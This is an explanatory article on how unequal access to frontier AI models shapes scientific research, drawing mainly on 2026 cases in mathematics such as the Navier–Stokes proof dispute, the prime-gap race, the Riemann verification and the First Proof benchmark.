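# Unequal access to frontier AI models and its effect on scientific research

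## What access to a frontier model means for a scientist

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and own these models. Scientists use them to search the literature, write code, analyse data and, increasingly, prove theorems, but their access varies widely. An employee of one of the companies may work with a model that nobody outside can use. A professor with a large grant may run dozens of copies of a public model, while a doctoral student elsewhere has only a free chatbot. The access gap is the difference between what researchers with the best access can do with AI and what everyone else can do. People disagree about whether this gap holds science back.

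### Models, tokens and agents

Developers train a model by passing very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between the units to improve the output. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. Training and deploying a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

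Running the finished model is a separate expense, and the one that matters to most scientists. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes, a token being a unit of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Producing each token takes computing power, called inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. Inference compute used to matter less, because better performance came mostly from training larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the main training and from extra computing at the time of use. "Reasoning" systems write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them markedly better at mathematics, coding and science. A user who can pay for more tokens can therefore get better work out of the same model.

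Agents multiply the effect. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to read and write files, run programs, search for papers and start further agents to share the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results from the summer of 2026. In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Using about sixty subagents and 31 million tokens, it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. They used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly four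 thousand times as many as the Claude run.

Both results came with a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. Writing a formal proof uses additional tokens. Anthropic reports that a team of agents needed about six billion tokens and a little under two weeks to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by conventional means. Formal proofs matter for the access gap because a mathematician who cannot use the model can still check its output, provided that somebody confirms that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. In chemistry and biology, somebody has to run an experiment to check a result.

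Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware instead of through a company's interface. The download is usually free, but suitable hardware costs money. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-8B, a small model that needs about 8 GB of memory just to load. A decent laptop can manage that. The strongest open-weight models are far larger than Qwen-8B, and they are still less capable than frontier models.

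### The layers of access

Employees of the companies that build the models have the most access, along with any outside partners a company lets in. They use models before release, including some that may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. This level of access does not require expertise. By Anthropic's account, the person behind the August result was Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician. He asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and when its first 650 ideas had all failed, he asked it to try again. Employee use is also cheaper because, as Gusev and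 Bernal Neira point out, the developer pays only for the computation, while a customer pays the list price.

Vetted users come next. After checking who they are, a company gives them something the general public does not get. This is sometimes a capability, as in Anthropic's verification programme for life-science organisations, but more often a lower price. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified research groups, and OpenAI planned to open its free ChatGPT for Academic Researchers to 10,000 participants at first, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. A seat is of little use to a scientist whose university has not cleared the tool. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls the difference between winning access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap".

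Large paying customers buy the public models by the token, through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software call the model. This costs more than a subscription, but it avoids the subscription's usage caps and lets customers build their own agents. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on the field's needs, treats API access as a need separate from chatbots and ready-made agents, and one that researchers cannot be expected to pay for themselves.

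Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use much the same models, up to a usage cap, through a chatbot or ready-made agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex. Fleming and colleagues judge that most individuals in the United States can afford the fee, but that it is a substantial burden for graduate students and postdocs. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* estimates that even the cheapest such plan costs more than 2% of average income in all but a handful of rich countries, although this measure leaves out what a university might pay on a scientist's behalf.

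Free users get little beyond a chatbot. Researchers at poorer universities and in the Global South often depend on restricted free tiers or older models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In some places, a provider does not offer its service, for commercial or legal reasons. Scientists there are left mainly with open-weight models, and even one with money, training and a good laboratory may have less access to frontier models than a student with a subscription elsewhere.

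### Why the same model can leave two researchers unequal

A scientist's layer determines which models they can use, but it explains little of the difference between two people in the same layer. The most useful framework for that difference comes from *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025). The term refers to disparities in power and outcomes that arise when people differ along three dimensions, which are their access to AI agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run.

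Availability is whether a person can use an agent. Somebody must offer it where that person lives, and the person must be able to afford it, understand its language and know how to operate it. A person who has access to a model still needs software around it, and some skill in setting it up, to have a working agent. Quality covers the agent's reasoning ability, speed and reliability, and the tools and databases it can reach. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Twenty agents can try twenty approaches to a problem in parallel, while a single agent has to try them in turn. But the advantage does not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that returns can fall steeply when the agents are near copies of one another, and that several weaker but varied agents may outperform one strong one.

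Suppose that two equally able optimisation theorists are working on the same open problem with GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models on public sale in September 2026. One has a subscription, while the other's institute pays by the token. The model is equally available to both. The quality of their access may differ if the institute's library gives its agents journals that the subscriber's agents cannot read, but the largest difference is in the quantity of access.

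Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, ran agents on several fields of theory using four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. They estimate that they spent most of the following weeks waiting for usage caps to reset. The same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered rates. The caps also limited checking, because tokens used for formal proofs could not go toward new results. They expect that two researchers with unequal access will produce unequal bodies of work, and that employers and funders will attribute the difference to talent.

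That forecast is plausible for output but less certain for knowledge. Even under their caps, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents wrote more in a day than the two researchers, who estimate that a full review would take them months, could read in a week. Where people still have to judge the results, a larger budget may mostly add to the unreviewed work.

### From building models to using them

The scientists described so far use a finished model as an instrument. Others build models, which requires training compute, data and scarce engineers, and others study them. A computer scientist who wants to know why a model makes a certain error may need its weights, and needs a version that stays in service long enough for others to repeat the experiment. A remedy for one group can therefore fail to help another. For example, a university that buys a cluster of graphics processors helps its staff train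 small models, but its physicists may still lack access to the best model for a hard calculation.

Until recently, the debate about academic access was almost entirely about building AI systems. "Democratizing" AI meant enabling everyone to create them, and Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the word this way in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on graphics processors unexpectedly won a well-known image-recognition contest that year, and AI research began to require far more computing power. They used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate how ten AI conferences would have developed without this shock. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference per year, and the world's top 50 universities published about 40 more.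 Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published about six fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed attributed the split in part to a "compute divide". The shift in who published is well supported, since it held up under a different university ranking and several placebo tests. The cause is less certain, because they had no record of how much computing power each university had. They relied instead on the wording of abstracts and a yearly figure for the computing power used for the best-known models. Large firms were also hiring away professors and held data that nobody else had, which could also have contributed to the shift.

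Later work found the gap between industry and academia widening. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* put industry's share of the largest models at 11% in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By 2024, no university in the world could build a frontier system, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of the best AI chips then available in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The usual proposed remedy was public computing power, so that academics could train their own models.

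Once companies began selling finished models, biologists and mathematicians could benefit without building anything, and the terms of sale began to matter to people who had never taken an interest in training models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), an audit of nine years of publications on language technology, found that this research now relies on a few commercial models and that model use is uneven across publication venues, institutions and countries. It concludes that "unequal access becomes unequal capability". Uneven use does not necessarily mean unequal access, because, as Sharp and colleagues observe, some people could use agents and choose not to. But the concern now extends beyond computer science. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley worries about mathematics and the life sciences, where he expects most discoveries to come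 from the few researchers, often company staff, who have the best models and the computing power to run them.

There are four competing views on scientists' access to frontier models. One is that science needs broad access to the best models, and Fleming and colleagues see no substitute for them in theoretical physics. Another is that published results are enough, since others can still build on a discovery made inside a company. A third view expects cheaper and open-weight models to close the gap, because the price of any given level of capability keeps falling. The last is that some restriction is warranted because the strongest models may be too dangerous to release widely, a fear Mills found among employees who work with them.

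## The case that science needs broad access

The argument for broad access starts from the claim that access to frontier models now determines who can solve certain hard problems. People get the best models by working for an AI company, being chosen by one, or paying. Far more people than these have good questions and the expertise to pursue them. Unequal access therefore prevents some discoveries and changes who makes the others. Each step of this argument has some evidence, nearly all of it from mathematics, and the claim about lost discoveries has the least.

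### From better models to lost discoveries

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website devoted to these problems, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. Each system had one attempt per problem and could spend $300 on it, and only a formal proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Two successes from single attempts are weak evidence for ranking models, and a model may find a correct argument that it cannot formalize in Lean within the budget. But the result suggests why small differences between models could matter so much. The second-best model does nearly as well as the best on routine work, but it may fail entirely on problems at the edge of what AI can do.

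Unreleased models seem to extend what AI can do in research. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an unreleased version of Astra on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. However, companies tend to announce successes but not failures, so outsiders cannot tell how often these models fail, or whether a model already on sale would have produced the same results.

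Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that an amateur named Price used ChatGPT to settle a question of Erdős's about primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The problem may have been easier than experts supposed. Price's result is good evidence both that people outside universities can do useful research and that some old problems can be solved without an unreleased model.

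Researchers get access to the best models through employment, selection or money, which have little to do with how good their research problems are. Hammersley's example of access through employment is Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who in July 2026 announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A few prominent academics are selected for access. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers disclosed in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that OpenAI had given him some models early, typically a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards, but had never paid him. Others pay for access themselves. Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London on a colleague who was surprised that some of the department's graduate students were paying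 $200 a month for frontier models, and who thought the students were crazy.

Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), thinks that promising problems are now the scarce resource in mathematics. If he is right, science would benefit if the many people who notice such problems had access to strong models. A company can run a model on every famous question, but it has no particular advantage in finding new ones.

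It is hard to show that unequal access has prevented discoveries. A theorem that went unproved because a mathematician lacked the right model leaves no record, and in the visible cases exclusive models have produced results sooner. The effect on who does science is easier to see. In June 2026, a working group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics warned in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) that hiring, funding and recognition may come to reward AI use for its own sake. That would disadvantage researchers without access and those unwilling to use tools from organisations whose values they do not share. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter for the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, Gualtieri (2026) fears that the leading American AI companies want to privatise scientific inquiry altogether and sell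 "science-as-a-service".

### The Navier–Stokes result

These worries became a public quarrel on 8 September 2026, when the company published OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). This was the work of the ten thousand agents that ran for 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

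where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and f any outside force per unit mass. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, and its official formulation allows a solver to show blow-up with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, for which the same question is a natural first target.

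Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Their breakthrough came on 15 August, according to Willison (2026), when they showed that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster credited the idea behind it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups of this kind. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' English explanation was barely readable. The pair began rewriting it step by step for other researchers.

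OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Since 28 August, the company had been training a new internal model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, giving different groups different versions of each question. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of an Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The agents produced a proof on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios'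 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how the rumour affected OpenAI's work. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, that it contacted them once its own proof was complete, and that it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing, a part of the prize problem that most people ignored, after hearing of the pair's work. He asked for the date of the first prompt and eventually learned that it was after information about their work had reached the company. According to Willison's summary, OpenAI offered to wait for the pair to publish, or to let Buckmaster write a paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The pair instead rushed to publish their own results. Scientific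 American reported that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's origins.

The dispute over data is narrower and probably more important to other scientists. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had trained on those sessions. He says OpenAI did not answer that question but told him that the model did not look up user data. In its post, OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also noted that the proofs differ significantly. Popular AI (2026) found no evidence that the pair's private work trained the model, in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. Even without proof of misuse, scientists may still hesitate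 to paste half-finished ideas into a chatbot.

The episode is better evidence than any benchmark that access decides who solves hard problems. Two experts with a year's start and good commercial tools reached the forced Euler equations. A company with an internal model went past them in under four days, and no budget would have let an outsider copy the run. Mathematicians got the theorem sooner, so this is a poor example of a lost discovery. But the people who had the idea lost out, and readers lost the careful write-up the pair had planned.

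### Four objections to private control

In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Koukoulopoulos (2026) objects to leaving frontier AI with a handful of companies. Some research involves sensitive, proprietary or classified data, so researchers need strong confidentiality and someone accountable for breaches. Prompts and uploaded drafts also contain unpublished partial results, and even the possibility that a later system might build on them undermines trust. Koukoulopoulos adds that competition rewards companies for fast, spectacular demonstrations, whereas in his field a theorem is most useful once other people have digested its ideas.

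His fourth objection is that unequal access could create a two-tier scientific system, in which a small group that AI companies employ, select or collaborate with would have research capabilities that everyone else lacks. Cheaper subscriptions and free seats do not answer this objection, because AI companies do not sell these tools.

How much unequal access matters depends on how long the upper tier keeps its lead. OpenAI published results from an unreleased version of Astra on 1 August and put GPT-6 Astra on sale in early September, so its staff had some version of the model to themselves for at least a month. A month is short in most sciences, but in a field where a capable model can solve a famous problem in days, even a few weeks' lead may be enough to take the most visible results. By the time outsiders could buy Astra, OpenAI was already training the stronger model that solved Navier–Stokes,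 and the two tiers remain as long as the company always has another model in development.

Equal access would not address the other three objections. If every scientist had the same subscription, their patient records and draft proofs would still sit on a company's servers, and the company would still benefit from quick publicity. The risk of exposure might even grow, since more unpublished work would pass through the same few firms. This is why Koukoulopoulos wants a publicly funded frontier system rather than better terms from the companies. He concedes that such a system could not stop the companies from pursuing their own results.

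### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have organised in response, and broad access is only one of several things they want. The Leiden Declaration calls for public computing infrastructure, research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and smaller systems that individuals can run. It also suggests that preserving mathematicians' values may justify a delay in obtaining results. One of those values is that a reader should, in principle, need no proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Signing it does not imply support for wider use of Claude or GPT, and some signatories would prefer that mathematics depended less on both.

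Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the highest honour in mathematics, issued their own declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 other medallists, 2026), three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They argue that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark damages the field. In their view, a solution is valuable mainly as a sign of new understanding, which people then develop through talks, simplifications and eventually textbooks. They say that rushed announcements skip the careful write-up and fail to cite earlier work, and that mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". The medallists do not ask for access, and wider access would not prevent most of the harms they describe. For example, a thousand mathematicians with OpenAI's internal model could use up a field's good training problems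 faster than OpenAI does alone.

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign. In his view, mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those, like him, who seek understanding to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. His position arguably supports broad access more strongly than the medallists' does. Someone who mainly wants to see a problem solved gains directly from a better solver, whereas on the medallists' view, giving more people a better solver may simply bring more unexplained proofs. Gowers also describes a loss that sharing models could not repair. His Cambridge group had been studying how people prove theorems in order to make computers do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work by succeeding without its insights.

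The most specific requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent mathematicians including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI's response to the medallists first prompted the group's formation. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is independent of every AI company, that its members are unpaid, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, beyond ordinary confidentiality. Its first task, which was urgent, was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results of its new internal model, which had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

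In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. Because the group expects them to continue, it also sets out how they should publish their results. For each result, it says, a company should name the model and disclose the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. The company should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. It should fund work to understand the proofs and let existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money. Capucci (2026) paraphrases the group as advising that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

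AGMAI proposes two ways to close the gap. Companies could keep their unreleased models away from open problems, which would mean fewer theorems, at least for a while, or they could open those models to all mathematicians, which would probably increase the already large number of results.

The group first consulted the mathematical community and received more than 600 replies in little more than a week. The survey asked about a specific situation, in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. Respondents were self-selected, and AGMAI reports "a clear plurality" behind its recommendations, which may not be a majority. The replies support orderly publication, but the survey did not measure how many mathematicians want access to frontier models themselves.

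### Prime gaps and the incentive to keep ideas secret

A week before the Navier–Stokes announcement, a smaller episode showed how access, priority and secrecy interact. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. Number theorists have not proved it, but they have proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed number, and they compete to lower that number. Yitang Zhang obtained the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013. A year later, a collaboration that included Tao had lowered it to 246, where it stayed for twelve years.

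On 31 August 2026 Julia Stadlmann, an early-career number theorist, posted a proof of 240. She had worked on it for two years without using AI for the mathematics, the code or the writing, according to the Chinese news report *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026). She reportedly had a first proof months earlier and was still strengthening it when she heard that OpenAI was about to release a result on the same problem. She posted what she had, saying she could not compete with a company's computing power.

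Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to reach a bound of 240 on gaps between primes on 15 August, before Stadlmann posted her result. He later lowered it to 188 and then 186. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he had chosen the problem to test the model, that number theory was not his field, and that readers should defer to specialists on the technical details. Stadlmann's record lasted three days, until the start-up Axiom Math announced 212 on 3 September. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous mathematician, says that bound built on Stadlmann's work. Anthropic announced 188, and OpenAI's 186 became public the same day.

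A statistician with an unreleased model had overtaken two years of specialist work, as one would expect from the two-tier argument. But GPT-6 Astra went on sale that week, and on 4 September Romyar Sharifi of UCLA prompted it to produce *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi and GPT-6 Astra, 2026). Once an academic could use the model, OpenAI's record fell within about a day. This is the best small example of how wider access can help the field as a whole. It did not help Stadlmann, whom any of several hundred number theorists with a subscription could now have overtaken. Equal access would have helped her only if she had been willing to use the model herself.

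Drawing on these weeks, Tao warned more generally on 8 September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort that solves it before the original project reaches its potential. Researchers may then stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Willison sees the same pattern in computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw is now enough for someone with agents to find it. By October, OpenAI's release had grown to 719 manuscripts, and Tao said that it had disrupted some junior researchers' projects, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*.

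So far, the evidence for greater secrecy consists of incentives and a few mixed cases. Stadlmann, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, had kept unfinished work to themselves, as mathematicians often do. When rumours spread, they published sooner than they wanted and in rougher form. The documented harm is therefore rushed publication. Greater secrecy is still a prediction, though a plausible one, because anyone who watched these episodes has a reason to say less at the next conference.

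Broad access would probably make scooping worse. At present only a few companies can prove a theorem from a rumour over a weekend. If every department could do it, a hint dropped in a seminar would reach many more capable rivals. But with a strong model, the person who had the idea could also finish in days instead of years, which would give rivals less time to overtake them. Which effect is larger depends on whether the originator's head start is long compared with the time a model needs, which for some problems is now only hours. Laboratory sciences are better protected, because a rival who hears a rumour about a protein still needs samples, equipment and months at the bench. They are most exposed in computational work, such as the analysis of public data, where the model can do most of the job.

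Changing what earns credit may therefore help researchers like Stadlmann more than changing who has access to the model. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends placing less value on the first proof of a result, especially where AI tools could supply the argument with little work. It also recommends credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI-generated work, and continued opportunities for people who do not use AI. For the transition, it suggests that mathematics departments consider accepting job applicants' research statements that omit future plans.

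## The case that published results are enough

Economists call published knowledge a public good because one person's use does not reduce another's, and nobody can easily stop others from using it. Once OpenAI had posted its Navier–Stokes proof, for example, a lecturer in Lagos could build on it as freely as OpenAI's own staff. A frontier model has neither property, because every token takes computing time that another user could have had, and the owner can refuse to sell access.

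People who worry little about the access gap argue that science needs somebody to run the best models on good problems and publish the results, and that it hardly matters who does so. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why private firms do too little basic research. Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so its ideal price is zero, but a firm that gives its findings away cannot recover what it spent on them. An AI company that spends millions of dollars on a proof and then gives it away seems to have solved this problem, at least for as long as it finds the publicity worth the money.

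Published results are enough only if outsiders can check them and build on them, and if the models' owners publish results that scientists want. The evidence is strongest for checking formal mathematics and weaker for everything else.

### Checking a result without the model

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible close to any given point, and the conjecture held that some other polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere. The counterexample that Alpöge announced in July 2026 takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

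(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A good undergraduate can confirm this in an afternoon. Hammersley describes how Alpöge's posts linked to the calculation on Wolfram Alpha, a public web calculator, and mathematicians validated it within a day. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report checking it on the day it was announced. They used Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension.

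Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that must all vanish, but only 120 that can be adjusted in a general polynomial of this degree. He concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Claude Fable, the model behind the discovery, therefore mattered a great deal to the search, but it is not needed to check the result.

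The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because no one will read Alpöge's proof in its original form, a library of 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds. First, the formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. Second, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the library was exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a proof of something subtly easier. Fourth, several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The communities ran the checks on an inert export so malicious code hidden in the source could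 not interfere.

Volunteers did all this quickly. By the evening of the first day, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run all 175,187 modules of the library through Lean's core checker, which rejected none, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). An independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a publicly sold Anthropic product, but the checkers are ordinary programs that need no AI.

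This level of assurance depends on how much a company publishes. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research mathematics. Where there is no Lean proof, specialists have to read the argument line by line, and their time is limited.

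### When the model is part of the evidence

Anyone with the right skills and equipment can test a proof or a new molecule, whoever produced it. In other research, the model is the measuring instrument. Suppose a historian has a model sort 50,000 wartime letters by the attitude each one expresses, and reports how opinion shifted. To verify the trend, a critic has to run the same model on the same letters or pay people to read a large sample.

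The model used in a published study may no longer exist when others try to repeat the work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions that year. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, then a code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used, though it later kept the model available to researchers. Both models are long obsolete, but companies still update and retire their models on their own schedules. Outsiders cannot repeat measurements of an unreleased model at all.

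Complaints about verification often confuse these two situations. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi argued that restricted access could stop researchers from independently verifying recent work, according to EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research* (2026). He is wrong about one of his examples, the Riemann proof, if verifying means establishing that the theorem is true. He has a better point about studying how Claude found the proof, which no Lean file records. His other example was an analysis, done with an unreleased model, of structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some newer encryption schemes. Other cryptographers can run a working attack if the analysts publish it, but they have nothing to check if the analysts only announce that one exists.

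Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University who helped produce the Leiden Declaration, told Gizmodo for *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that its easiest recommendation to carry out may be for researchers to disclose the tools they used, and that regulating the AI industry should also be a priority. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complains that companies often hold back key details of how a model reached its conclusions. Both concerns matter for judging a company's claims about its model, such as whether it worked without human help, how much a proof cost or what share of attempted problems it solves. They don't cast doubt on a theorem that Lean has checked.

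The mathematicians who run First Proof, a nonprofit benchmark, found how hard such claims are to test. In February 2026 they posted ten small results from their own unpublished papers, kept the proofs secret and gave everyone a week to find them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and about six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared correct, and that together the two companies at least partly solved eight of the ten. In the team's own trials, the best public models had proved two. Outside groups that linked several public models together added only one more.

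The difference between eight and three could be because the companies had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Google said that nobody had intervened, but First Proof could not confirm this. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that if a model was not public, the team would have to run it themselves, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing".

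The final rules for the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), were stricter. They admitted only models that the public could use on 28 May 2026, either directly or through a harness, which is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. The organisers ran every system on their own cloud machines for up to 24 hours without human input. Entrants had to log their systems' reasoning and let First Proof publish the code, the logs and all the output. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three entries were academic harnesses. Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system.

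The referees' reports also show why reading informal proofs takes so long. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result they needed. Several solutions to one problem reused phrasing and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it.

These rules made the benchmark reproducible but left out the strongest systems. The public can learn from First Proof what a model on sale can do, but everyone has to rely on the company's account of an unreleased one. Abouzaid and his co-organisers add in a footnote that the public can use the released models "given sufficient funding". In the third round, in October, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888, according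 to First Proof (2026). A mathematician who wanted to repeat the ProofCouncil run would have everything she needs except, perhaps, the money. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000, and every one of its solutions contained major errors. The organisers reported concerns that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

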